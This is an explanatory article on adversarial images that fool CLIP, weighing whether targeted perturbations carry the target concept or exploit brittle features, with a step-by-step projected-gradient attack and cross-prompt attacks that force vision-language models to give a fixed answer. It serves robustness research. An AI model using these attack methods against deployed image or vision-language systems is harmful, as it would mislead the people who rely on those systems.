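# Do adversarial images for CLIP carry the target concept or exploit a brittle feature?

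## How does CLIP match images with words, and how can it be fooled?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI released it in January 2021 and described its design in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). A user supplies a photograph and some candidate descriptions, CLIP scores each description, and the one with the highest score becomes the label. Other groups have since trained models with the same design, and people loosely call those CLIP too. Zhang, Huang and colleagues note in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) that most large vision-language models take their image-processing component from CLIP. Its weaknesses can therefore spread beyond the original model.

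CLIP is severely vulnerable to adversarial images, which are altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies them while people see nothing wrong. After changes too faint to notice, a photograph of a plane can match the word "deer" better than the word "airplane". In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (2021), Stanislav Fort found that such images often match other descriptions of a deer as well, and concluded that they look like the broad concept of a deer to the model. The competing view is that the attack exploits some brittle pattern with no real connection to deer. Judging between the two views requires knowing how CLIP scores a match between an image and a description.

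### Two encoders and one space

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. Because both kinds have the same length, a program can compare a picture directly with a sentence by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

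$$s(x,c)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(c)\|}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $g(c)$ is the embedding of text $c$. This cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million images with their captions. At each step the model receives a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption, $N^2$ numbers in all. Only $N$ of them belong to true pairs. Training then adjusts the encoders to raise those $N$ similarities and lower the rest, which is why the method has the name "contrastive". For unit-length image embeddings $v_i$ and text embeddings $t_j$, the image-to-text half of the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

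$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

and a mirror-image term does the same from text to image. The number $\tau$, the temperature, controls how much small differences count. CLIP learns it along with everything else: it starts at 0.07 and settles at 0.01, according to Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies every similarity by 100. A lead of 0.05, which looks negligible, then becomes a lead of 5 in the exponent and makes one caption about 148 times as probable as another.

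CLIP's training procedure doesn't specify categories or features such as antlers. From pictures of deer, CLIP learns whatever helps it pick the right caption out of a batch. Any pixel pattern that helps will lower the loss, whether or not a person would recognise it as part of a deer.

### Written descriptions as a classifier

To sort photographs into classes, a user writes one sentence per class, for instance "a photo of a deer". Such a sentence is a prompt. CLIP embeds each prompt and converts the similarities into probabilities with the softmax function:

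$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $k$. The class with the highest probability is the answer. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model has had no labelled examples of the task. It works well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, measured 88.1% accuracy for one version of CLIP on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes that include airplane and deer, and 63.9% on the much larger ImageNet.

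The text encoder turns the prompts into the weights of a classifier. If we stack the prompt embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_K$ as the rows of a matrix $W$, the formula above is the softmax of $100\,Wv$, which has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary image classifier. In an ordinary classifier, training fixes $W$. The row for "deer" is a list of numbers attached to, say, output five, and rewording the label doesn't change it. In CLIP, anyone can produce a new $W$ by typing new prompts.

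This lets a researcher alter an image until it matches "a photo of a deer", then score the same pixels against a new prompt, such as "an animal with antlers". The image and its embedding stay the same, and only the weights change. An ordinary classifier does not allow this. A researcher could train a new last layer, but that requires labelled pictures, and the new row of weights would stand for the same bare label as the old one.

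It follows from the softmax that only differences between similarities affect the answer. For two classes,

$$\log\frac{p(\text{deer}\mid x)}{p(\text{airplane}\mid x)}=100\;v\cdot(t_{\text{deer}}-t_{\text{airplane}})$$

so an attacker who wants "deer" to beat "airplane" has to move the image embedding $v$ along one direction, the difference between two text embeddings.

### The modality gap

A natural image and a caption that matches it well have a CLIP cosine similarity of only about 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees between their embeddings. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, used CLIP to filter image–caption pairs from the web for a public dataset. After inspecting examples by eye, they decided to drop every pair that scored below 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*,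 scored ten famous paintings against their titles. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title, and between 0.03 and 0.20 with the titles of the others.

These low scores result from the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image embeddings and text embeddings occupy in the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues introduced the term in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions, scaled every embedding to length one, and found that the centre of the images was 0.82 away from the centre of the texts. Embeddings within each region are close together. Pairs of photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 in CLIP's image encoder, so a photograph tends to lie closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption.

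Liang and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to the encoders' random starting weights, which place their outputs in different narrow cones, and to the loss, which then keeps the cones apart. Mager and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss alone. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed both altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the embeddings still separated almost as soon as training began.

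The gap alone does not harm classification. Each prompt embedding is the sum of a part $m$ that all the prompts share and a part $u_k$ of its own. Its similarity to the image embedding $v$ is $v\cdot m+v\cdot u_k$, and since $v\cdot m$ is the same for every class, it cancels in the softmax. But the gap leaves a wide range of scores above 0.3 unused, and Freiberger and colleagues reached that range with artificial images.

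### How an attack changes the pixels

The source class is the class an image actually shows. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a different class, the target class, and changes the image to make CLIP label it as that class. For example, the attacker might alter a picture of an aeroplane to make CLIP label it "deer". In an untargeted attack, any label other than the source class will do.

The attacker also limits how much any single pixel value can change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. Digital images usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 1/255 therefore lets each colour value change by at most one level on the original scale, and a budget of 4/255 by at most four.

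*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step method for changing an image within this budget. Training uses calculus to find how each weight of a network affects the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed, uses the same calculus to find how each pixel value affects the loss, and then moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Each change is tiny, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and the small increases in the loss add up.

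Projected gradient descent, the usual attack today, replaces the single large step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that it is the strongest attack of its type. A targeted version of the attack works as follows against CLIP.

1. Start from the original image $x$, or from a random point within the budget around it.
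2. Embed the current image, compare it with the prompts, and compute the loss $L=-\log p(\text{target}\mid x^{(i)})$, which is large while the target looks improbable.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value it shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
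5. Project: if a value has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, set it back to the limit, and likewise if it has left the range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat from the second step, typically between ten and a hundred times.

In one line, with $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the projection:

$$x^{(i+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(i)}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(x^{(i)},\text{target}\big)\Big)$$

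The untargeted version replaces the target with the true class and the minus sign with a plus sign to make the true class unlikely.

The loss also determines which way the attack pushes the embedding. Differentiating $L$ with respect to $v$ shows that $L$ falls fastest in the direction $t_{\text{target}}-\sum_k p_k t_k$, which is the target's embedding minus the average of all the prompt embeddings, weighted by their current probabilities. At first, nearly all the probability is on "airplane", so the attack pushes about equally towards "deer" and away from "airplane". Throughout the attack, the direction depends on the exact prompts in the list.

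Many different perturbations can fool a network equally well. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from up to 100,000 random points around a single image and reached almost the same loss each time, although the perturbations they compared were far apart and nearly at right angles. Their networks were ordinary classifiers of digits and small photographs, so the result need not carry over to CLIP, but it is a reason not to assume that there is only one "deer pattern" for an attack to find.

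Without a defence, CLIP loses almost all its accuracy under attack. Using ten steps and a budget of 1/255, Wang and colleagues cut its accuracy from 88.1% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.9% to zero on ImageNet. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller version of the model on twelve datasets. Average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 3.4% at 1/255, and to 0.07% at 4/255. These attacks were untargeted. Wang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks at 4/255, which again cut ImageNet accuracy to zero, but that figure measures only how often CLIP still chose the true label, not how often it chose the attacker's target. Defences recover some of the lost accuracy. Malik and colleagues kept accuracy near 60% at budgets up to 16/255, but this was against an attacker who ignored the defence. When Wang and colleagues let the attacker attack their own defence directly, its accuracy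 on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2%.

### An aeroplane becomes a deer

This table shows how small a change can fool CLIP. The numbers are invented for illustration, but they are in the range that CLIP produces for natural images. Each cell gives the similarity and, in brackets, the resulting probability at a temperature of 0.01.

| Image | "a photo of an airplane" | "a photo of a deer" | "a photo of a ship" |
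|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.28 (99.96%) | 0.18 (0.005%) | 0.20 (0.03%) |
| Altered image A | 0.20 (0.09%) | 0.27 (99.88%) | 0.19 (0.03%) |
| Altered image B | 0.15 (4.7%) | 0.18 (93.6%) | 0.14 (1.7%) |

For the original photograph, multiplying the similarities by 100 gives 28, 18 and 20. "Airplane" leads "deer" by 10, which makes it about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable, so the model appears almost certain. In image A, the attack has raised the deer similarity by 0.09, to 0.27, and lowered the airplane similarity by 0.08, to 0.20. Both shifts would be hard to spot in a list of raw scores, but the model now appears almost certain that the image shows a deer. The altered airplane photograph matches "a photo of a deer" about as well as a real photograph of a deer would.

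Image B is also labeled "deer", but its similarity to the deer prompt is 0.18, no higher than before the attack. "Deer" ranks first with 93.6% because the other two similarities have fallen, leaving those prompts as even worse matches. Rewording the prompts would not necessarily reveal this difference between the two images. If the drop for "airplane" extends to "a vehicle that flies", then "an animal with antlers" may also rank first without any rise in its own similarity. The two images can be told apart by their raw similarities, but not by their labels.

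Image A scores well against the deer prompt, with a similarity of 0.27. But even this score doesn't show whether the new pixels contain something that photographs of deer have in common, or only push the encoder's output in the required direction in a way that no photograph of a deer would.

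## What did the original experiment find, and what could explain it?

Fort published his experiment on 12 January 2021, the week after OpenAI announced CLIP. He wanted to know whether CLIP had adversarial images and, if so, whether an image altered to match "dog" would still match when the label changed to "hound".

### Three sets of labels

Fort used CIFAR-10 and gave CLIP the ten bare class names, such as "airplane" and "deer", as prompts. Without further training, CLIP labelled 87.37% of the test images correctly, slightly below what he could get from a small network trained for the task.

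He then ran targeted attacks with an arbitrarily chosen step size of 0.1 until CLIP gave the target class the probability he wanted. The probability typically passed 90% in fewer than 100 steps. The altered images still looked like the originals, and he found it easy to change CLIP's classification from one class to another.

Next, he kept the altered pixels and changed the labels. He had made the adversarial images using plain names such as "cat", "dog" and "airplane". A second set of labels replaced these with synonyms, such as "kitty" for "cat" and "hound" for "dog". With these labels, an aeroplane image altered to match "frog" matched "toad". A third set used descriptions instead of names, such as "a four legged creature that barks" for a dog and "vehicle that flies in the air" for an aeroplane. With these, an aeroplane image altered to match "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest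 and has antlers", while the original photograph still matched the aeroplane description.

This is wording transfer, meaning that an adversarial image made with one prompt also works with other descriptions of the same class. Fort reported that images transferred to the vague descriptions "to a much lower extent" than to the synonyms. He still took the result as support for the concept hypothesis, the view that the altered image "actually looks like the broad concept of e.g. a dog to the classifier" and is not "a brittle quirk of the model". The argument for it is that the attack never used the words "forest" or "antlers". If the perturbation exploited some accident in how CLIP encodes the word "deer", it should not make the image match a description without that word.

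### What the post does not measure

The post shows a few examples and links to a notebook for making more, but it gives no success rates over many images. Fort's phrase "a much lower extent" could therefore describe a result that gives the concept hypothesis good support or almost none. Suppose an attack turns 100 aeroplanes into "deer" and 95 of them also match a synonym. If 60 matched the description with the antlers, the concept hypothesis would have good support. If only 15 did, the result would barely exceed the 10 expected from choosing at random among ten descriptions.

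Even a figure of 60 would be hard to interpret without knowing how often CLIP matches the same description to real deer. Many photographs of deer show no antlers or forest, and such details may be invisible anyway in CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. The altered aeroplanes would do almost as well as real deer if CLIP matched the description to 65 of 100 deer, but much worse if it matched 99. The post doesn't compare the altered images with natural images of the target class.

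Raw similarities need a comparison of this kind too. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a valley to match "stupa", a type of Buddhist monument, and compared its embedding with those of 10,000 random words and the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The adversarial labels at the top of the ranking had abnormally high similarities, while the ranking for the unaltered photograph showed no such jump. An attack may therefore make an image match the target's name better than a real photograph of the target would. But this evidence comes from a single image, which was compared with the original valley photograph and not with photographs of stupas.

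The post also doesn't state a perturbation budget, and Fort judged by eye that the changes were small. Without a tight limit, an attack could add a faint deer to the sky, and the image would then unsurprisingly match several descriptions of a deer. Even a budget of 1/255 is enough to make CLIP mislabel almost all the images it would otherwise label correctly, but that doesn't show whether such small changes can also make an image match new descriptions of the target.

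### Handwritten stickers

Two months later, in *Pixels still beat text*, Fort tested whether written words could protect an image. OpenAI had just shown that a note reading "iPod" could make CLIP mislabel an apple. Fort wrote the CIFAR-10 class names by hand and pasted pictures of them onto the 10,000 test images. With the correct name on every image, accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. A wrong name usually changed the label to that name.

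Fort found that an image containing both a frog and the word FROG was no more resistant to attack than an image of a frog alone. A small change to the pixels still made CLIP label it "automobile" with high confidence. When a sticker had already changed an image's label, a pixel attack could change it again, to one that matched neither the sticker nor the animal. When he alternated stickers and pixel attacks on the same image, the label matched whichever he had applied last.

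He also restricted which parts of the image the attack could change. In one test, he started with an image of a bird with a DEER sticker, which CLIP labelled a deer, and altered it to make CLIP label it "automobile". CLIP gave "automobile" a probability of 98% when he changed all the pixels and 96% when he changed only those outside the sticker. The attack was weaker when he used the same perturbation budget only on the sticker, and in many cases such attacks failed to change the label. He suggested that the sticker's small area might explain this.

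He then took the DEER sticker, whose pixels the attack had altered towards "automobile", and pasted it onto other, unaltered photographs. In the two examples he shows, the probabilities of "deer" and "automobile" both rose slightly, but CLIP gave each photograph its true label. He concluded that the attack on the sticker was "quite brittle".

The mathematics of the attack explains why a perturbation might fail to survive such a move. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the embedding changes by approximately

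$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx J(x)\,\delta$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. The attack chooses $\delta$ to suit $J(x)$, and $J$ depends on the whole image. On a new photograph $x'$, the same altered sticker changes the embedding by $J(x')\,\delta$, which may point somewhere else entirely. A small picture of a car would be different. CLIP has learned to respond to cars against many backgrounds, so a pasted car should push the embedding towards "automobile" on most photographs. The attacked sticker did so only slightly, which suggests that its effect depended on the pixels around it.

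This test is weak, though. Pasting the sticker elsewhere left most of the perturbation behind if the attack covered the whole image, and if the attack was confined to the sticker, the perturbation was weak to begin with. The experiment also lacked a control with an unattacked DEER sticker on the same photographs. CLIP usually labels an image with the word on an unattacked sticker, so its failure to choose "deer" suggests that the perturbation still disrupted the written word on the new images but no longer produced the label "automobile".

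### Durability and representation

Fort's contrast between a "broad concept" and a "brittle quirk" combines two questions. The first is how easily the perturbation stops working, for instance when it is moved or the picture around it changes, and the second is what the model represents while the perturbation works. An altered image of an aeroplane might have an embedding indistinguishable from that of a real deer, yet lose its "deer" label when shifted by a pixel. Another perturbation might keep working after any amount of cutting and pasting, but raise the score only for the exact word "deer" and not for "stag".

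The two posts are compatible because moving a sticker tests how durable the perturbations are, while rewording the labels tests what they represent. The March result is evidence that the perturbations are brittle, but it provides little evidence about whether they resemble a concept when they do work.

Different parts of the model may also represent different things. Every rewording test relies on the final embedding, because CLIP compares only that embedding with the text. The versions of CLIP that Fort and Whitaker (2025) used in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* turn an image of 150,528 pixel values into an embedding of 512 numbers, so a great many images must have nearly the same embedding.

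Fort and Whitaker started from a written description and optimised an image to match it. Adjusting the pixels directly produced patterns that look like noise to people. They then built the image as a sum of components at resolutions from a single pixel up to the full 224 by 224, and added random shifts and noise during the optimisation. This produced recognisable pictures, including volcanic eruptions and winter nights in Cambridge. Fort and Whitaker regard both natural pictures and adversarial patterns as "genuinely predictive of the embedding".

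An altered image of an aeroplane could therefore have the same final embedding as an image of a deer without containing anything a person would recognise as part of a deer. Its representations in the network's earlier layers may not match those of a deer image either. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) found that, in an ordinary classifier, attacked images kept the character of the source class until the last few layers. The rewording experiment can support the concept hypothesis only for the final embedding, not for the whole network.

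### Five explanations

The simplest alternative to the concept hypothesis is that the attack exploits a quirk of one label. CLIP's embedding of the word "deer" reflects the word's meaning, but may also reflect its spelling, length and accidents of training. An attack that relied on these other properties would fail if the label changed. The "toad" example counts against this explanation, at least for that image.

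According to the concept hypothesis, the attack gives the aeroplane's image embedding properties that photographs of deer share, so the image scores higher with any good description of a deer. High scores with several descriptions aren't enough to establish this, because Freiberger and colleagues made single images that scored highly with many widely varying prompts, although people found the images unrecognisable or unrelated to the prompts. Descriptions of the target must also gain more than they would just from resembling the attacker's prompt.

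That resemblance could explain the transfer by itself. CLIP's text encoder tends to give similar sentences similar embeddings, so an attack that pushes the image embedding towards "deer" also pushes it towards every text embedding nearby, whatever the new pixels contain. "Toad" is presumably closer to "frog" than the sentence about the forest and the antlers is to "deer", which would also explain the weaker transfer to vague descriptions.

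Alternatively, the perturbation may contain real information about deer that people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that natural photographs contain "non-robust features", faint patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. They argue that, to a classifier, "a tail" or "ears" is no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. A perturbation made of such features would be both fragile and informative, so durability and representation need separate tests.

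The last explanation is interference. Neural networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Each concept has a direction in the network's internal space, and when there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Let $a_i$ be the strength of concept $i$, and $d_i$ its direction, scaled to length one. A network that measures concept $j$ along its direction obtains

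$$d_j\cdot\sum_i a_i d_i=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(d_j\cdot d_i)$$

The first term is the concept itself, and the sum is interference from all the others. In a natural image, most of the strengths are near zero and the interference stays small. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how an attacker can make the interference large by raising many overlapping concepts slightly at once. For example, if 100 concepts unrelated to deer each overlap with the deer direction by 0.05, and the attack raises each of them by 0.1, the reading for "deer" rises by 0.5 although $a_{\text{deer}}$ has not changed.

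Experiments provide evidence that interference can cause vulnerability, though not yet in CLIP. In the small artificial networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a simple network with as many dimensions as classes, so that no directions had to overlap. None of their 1,000 attacks on it succeeded.

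Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, which forced the class directions to overlap. An attack that turned a truck into a car also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse". To test whether overlap explained such side effects, they compared the attack's push on each class other than the source and target with the push that the overlaps predicted. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, and only 0.16 when it had ten. The network with two dimensions was a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on unaltered images against 89.3% for the one with ten. But the same trend appeared without a narrow layer, when they used stronger regularisation to make the network rely on fewer dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

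In CLIP, the interference explanation is partly the same as the explanation from text embeddings. The class directions at CLIP's output are the text embeddings themselves, so overlap between directions there is the same as closeness between descriptions. However, the text-embedding explanation concerns descriptions of the same thing, such as "deer" and "stag", while interference involves unrelated concepts and can build up inside the image encoder before any comparison with text.

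| Explanation | What produces the match with the target | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of one label | Accidents in how CLIP encodes the attacked wording | When the wording changes, the image goes back to matching its source class |
| Concept hypothesis | Properties that the image embedding shares with photographs of the target class | New descriptions of the target gain more than their closeness to the attacked prompt explains |
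| Closeness of text embeddings | A push towards one prompt is also a push towards its neighbours | The text embeddings alone forecast how much each new description gains |
| Non-robust features of the class | Faint patterns that occur in real photographs of the target | A model trained on attacked images, with the target class as their label, does well on unaltered photographs |
| Interference between directions | Small increases in many unrelated concepts that overlap with the target | The attack also shifts unrelated classes, by amounts that follow from the overlaps |

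Fort's examples are mainly evidence against the explanation based on a quirk of one label. They do not distinguish between the other four explanations, because under each of them an image of an aeroplane altered to match "frog" could also match "toad".

More than one of the five explanations may be true. If CLIP recognises deer partly by faint patterns in the pixels, a perturbation made of those patterns would fit both the concept hypothesis and the explanation from non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference could also produce the training result in the table, because an attack combines parts of the network that are useful for real images. Observing that result would therefore not rule out interference. Different attacks on the same model may work in different ways. Ilyas and colleagues themselves point to adversarial images, built by another researcher, that do not exploit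 non-robust features.

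## Do adversarial images still work when the description changes?

In their 2026 work on making CLIP more robust, Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Fort's. They argue that an attack made with one prompt often fits the phrasing, such as "photo of a", more than it fits the class. They say it can fail when the template changes to "an image of a", and that an attack made with the word "dog" may not transfer to "a barking animal". Fort had used almost the same description, "a four legged creature that barks", and counted the partial transfer to such labels as evidence for the concept hypothesis.

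### Three ways to score the same image

The evidence comes from six animal classes in ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs to lower their cosine similarity to a template naming the true class, such as "a photo of a platypus". They then counted how often each of three measures showed lower similarity to the true class for the altered image than for the original. With the template itself, similarity fell in 100% of cases, as expected, because the attack minimised that similarity.

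The second measure, CuPL ("customized prompts via language models"), keeps the whole image but replaces the template with sentences a language model wrote about how the class looks, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". The similarity fell in 64.8% of cases under CuPL.

WCA, or weighted visual-text cross alignment, uses sentences of the same kind and also cuts the image into crops. It compares every crop $x_i$ with every sentence $c_j$ and adds up the results:

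$$\text{WCA}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,s(x_i,c_j)$$

Here $s$ is CLIP's usual cosine similarity, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the weights of crop $i$ and sentence $j$. Under WCA, the similarity fell in only 28.6% of cases.

If the perturbation were unrelated to the new text, the similarity would rise about as often as it fell, so 64.8% is only modestly above chance. The WCA figure is odder because it is well below 50%. For most images, the attack left the match with the true class unchanged or improved it. Overfitting to a phrase would explain an attack that has no effect under a new measure, but not one that tends to improve the match. Zhang and colleagues call the increases surprising and do not explain them.

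Cropping probably explains much of this. CuPL and WCA use similar sentences, so most of the drop from 64.8% to 28.6% must come from what WCA does to the image. An attack fits its perturbation to one exact set of pixels. A crop, enlarged to the size that CLIP expects, is a different input, and the same perturbation may push its embedding elsewhere, much as Fort's attacked sticker lost its effect on other photographs. This effect concerns how well the perturbation survives changes to the image rather than what it represents. The comparison did not score crops against the original template, which would have separated the effect of the cropping from the effect of the wording.

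### A fall in similarity and a change of label

The CuPL result is therefore the one that bears on wording transfer, and it measures something different from what Fort measured.

| | Fort | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the attack | Towards a chosen class | Away from the true class |
| New text | Synonyms and descriptions of the target class | Descriptions of the true class |
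| Sign of success | The target beats nine other labels | Similarity to the true class falls by any amount |
| Image at scoring | Whole | Whole for CuPL, crops for WCA |

A fall in similarity to the true description is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of label. Suppose an attack on a photograph of a platypus raises its similarity to the platypus description from 0.30 to 0.31, and to the beaver description from 0.25 to 0.35. The comparison would count this as a failed attack, yet CLIP would now assign "beaver" a probability of about 98% against "platypus". If the platypus score instead fell from 0.30 to 0.29 and nothing else changed, the attack would count as a success even though the label stayed the same. CLIP's confidence in the true class depends on that class's lead over the others, which Zhang and colleagues did not plot. A higher score therefore does not establish their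 suggestion that CLIP has become more confident in the true class.

The direction of the attack also matters, because the concept hypothesis is about what an altered image comes to resemble. If an untargeted attack turns a dog into a "wolf", the hypothesis predicts that the image will match other descriptions of a wolf. It makes a much weaker prediction about descriptions of a dog, since many descriptions of a dog's appearance (four legs, fur, pointed ears) also fit a wolf. All six classes are animals, so this overlap could be large, and some of the 35.2% of images that kept or improved their match might have changed concept completely.

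The loss may also have encouraged the overfitting. Split the template's embedding $t_y$, as before, into the shared part $m$, which includes whatever "a photo of a" contributes, and the part $u_y$ for class $y$. The attack lowers

$$v\cdot t_y=v\cdot m+v\cdot u_y$$

and it can do so through either term. If it lowers $v\cdot m$, the image matches "a photo of a dog" less well, but it also matches "a photo of a cat" less well, and the label need not change. CuPL's sentences don't contain the words "a photo of a", so a reduction of this kind might hardly show up under CuPL. An attack on class probabilities gains nothing from $v\cdot m$, which cancels in the softmax, and has to work on the differences between classes. So the dependence on phrasing that Zhang and colleagues found may be partly a property of attacks that minimise one similarity, and may be weaker in attacks like Fort's, which raised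 the target's probability among ten labels.

This means the two results can both be right, but it doesn't establish Fort's conclusion, for which he gave examples but no success rates.

### Attacking several descriptions at once

Zhang and colleagues respond to the problem with a three-step method they call a semantic-ensemble attack. It lowers an image's average similarity to several descriptions of its class.

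1. A language model answers the question "What does a dog look like?" several times. In a second version, a model that accepts images sees five photographs of the class and describes both its general appearance and what sets it apart.
2. CLIP's text encoder compares each answer with the bare class name, and only the five closest answers stay. This removes inventions, such as a description of a dog as a winged mythical creature.
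3. Projected gradient descent changes the pixels to minimise the average similarity to the remaining descriptions.

With $M$ descriptions whose embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_M$ have length one, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v\cdot t_m=v\cdot\bar t,\qquad \bar t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}t_m$$

The right-hand side shows that the attack still optimizes against a single vector, the mean of the text embeddings. The benefit comes from the averaging. Suppose each $t_m$ consists of a part shared by all descriptions of a dog and a part specific to its wording. If the wording-specific parts are unrelated to one another, averaging five embeddings shrinks the wording-specific part to $1/\sqrt5$, about 45%, of its usual length. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) averages the embeddings of several templates for the same reason. The second step keeps the descriptions nearest to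 the class name, so the ensemble contains few of the remote descriptions that would be the hardest test of a broad concept.

The attack is meant for adversarial training, in which the image encoder learns from attacked images generated anew throughout training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet, and tested it on 15 other datasets with an attack budget of 1/255. Its average accuracy under a 100-step attack was 35.4%, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method, which makes its attacks with one template, and 6.6% for a CLIP model trained only on unaltered images. Accuracy on unaltered images was also slightly higher, at 55.3% compared with 54.6% for the earlier method. When they trained on the full ImageNet instead, the new method scored 30.8% under attack and the same template-based method scored 29.0%. A different template-based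 method scored higher than both, at 32.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was eight points lower.

These gains would fit the idea that attacks on a single template miss part of what makes a class recognisable, but they are indirect evidence for it, and one of the control experiments fits it badly. If variety in the descriptions produced the improvement, more descriptions should help, at least up to a point. On four datasets, average accuracy under attack was 50.3% with one description per class, 50.8% with two, 43.9% with three, 45.4% with four, 53.2% with five, and between 45% and 49% with six to ten. A single description did better than most of the ensembles, and also better than the template-based method, which averages about 47% on the same datasets. Zhang and colleagues chose five because it scored best, and their final results include the four datasets they used to make that choice.

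### Thirteen templates

The closest thing to a measurement of wording transfer in CLIP is in an appendix. Zhang and colleagues tested two encoders, one trained with the semantic-ensemble attack and one with the template-based method, on 13 templates, each followed by the class name. Training had used one of the templates, "This is a photo of a", and the 12 new ones included "a plastic", "a cartoon" and "a tattoo of the". Under attack, the encoder from template-based training had an average accuracy across three datasets of 46.8% with the training template and between 43.6% and 46.8% with the new ones. The other encoder scored five to seven points higher with every template.

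The appendix does not specify whether new attacks were generated for each template or attacks made with the familiar template were reused. If they were new, the table shows how robust the encoder is under each template but provides no evidence about transfer. If they were reused, the table would show nearly complete transfer, because accuracy would have recovered under a different template if the attacks had stopped working. The encoder from template-based training kept between 58% and 61% of its ordinary accuracy under each of the 13 templates, including the familiar one.

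Under either reading, the table does not support the claim that attacks overfit the phrase "photo of a". But the results are for adversarially trained encoders, and ordinary CLIP might behave differently. The most important test of the concept hypothesis would use a description that omits the class name, such as Fort's forest animal with antlers, but every template in the appendix includes the name.

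### Models that answer in words

Researchers have measured transfer between prompts more thoroughly in models that take a picture with a question or instruction and write an answer. In *An Image is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) altered images to make three of these models, Flamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, give one fixed answer whatever the user asked. The target answer was usually "unknown", and an attack succeeded only if the output matched the target exactly.

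In these experiments, a prompt is a question such as "Can you see a bus in the image?" or an instruction such as "Classify the content of this image", whereas in CLIP it is a candidate description of the picture. Rewording a CLIP prompt gives the target class another name. Changing the question or instruction changes the task but leaves the target text exactly the same. An adversarial image could therefore transfer poorly between questions but perfectly between names for a deer, or the reverse.

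Transfer between prompts was indeed poor. Luo and colleagues made images for Flamingo using one prompt and tested them on others, with a budget of 16/255, four times the largest budget usually used in attacks on CLIP. The images succeeded 17% to 37% of the time, depending on the target text. Using ten prompts during the attack raised the rate for the target text "unknown" from 22% to 62%, but using a hundred brought no further gain. Their method, CroPA (Cross-Prompt Attack), reached 74% with ten prompts. It also perturbs the prompt's embedding and trains the two perturbations against each other. The image perturbation makes the target text more probable, while the prompt perturbation makes it less probable. The attacker then discards the prompt perturbation. Because the image was trained to work despite it, the image is more likely to work with a new prompt.

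Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting CroPA* and got similar results, with success rates of 23% to 40% for images made with one prompt.

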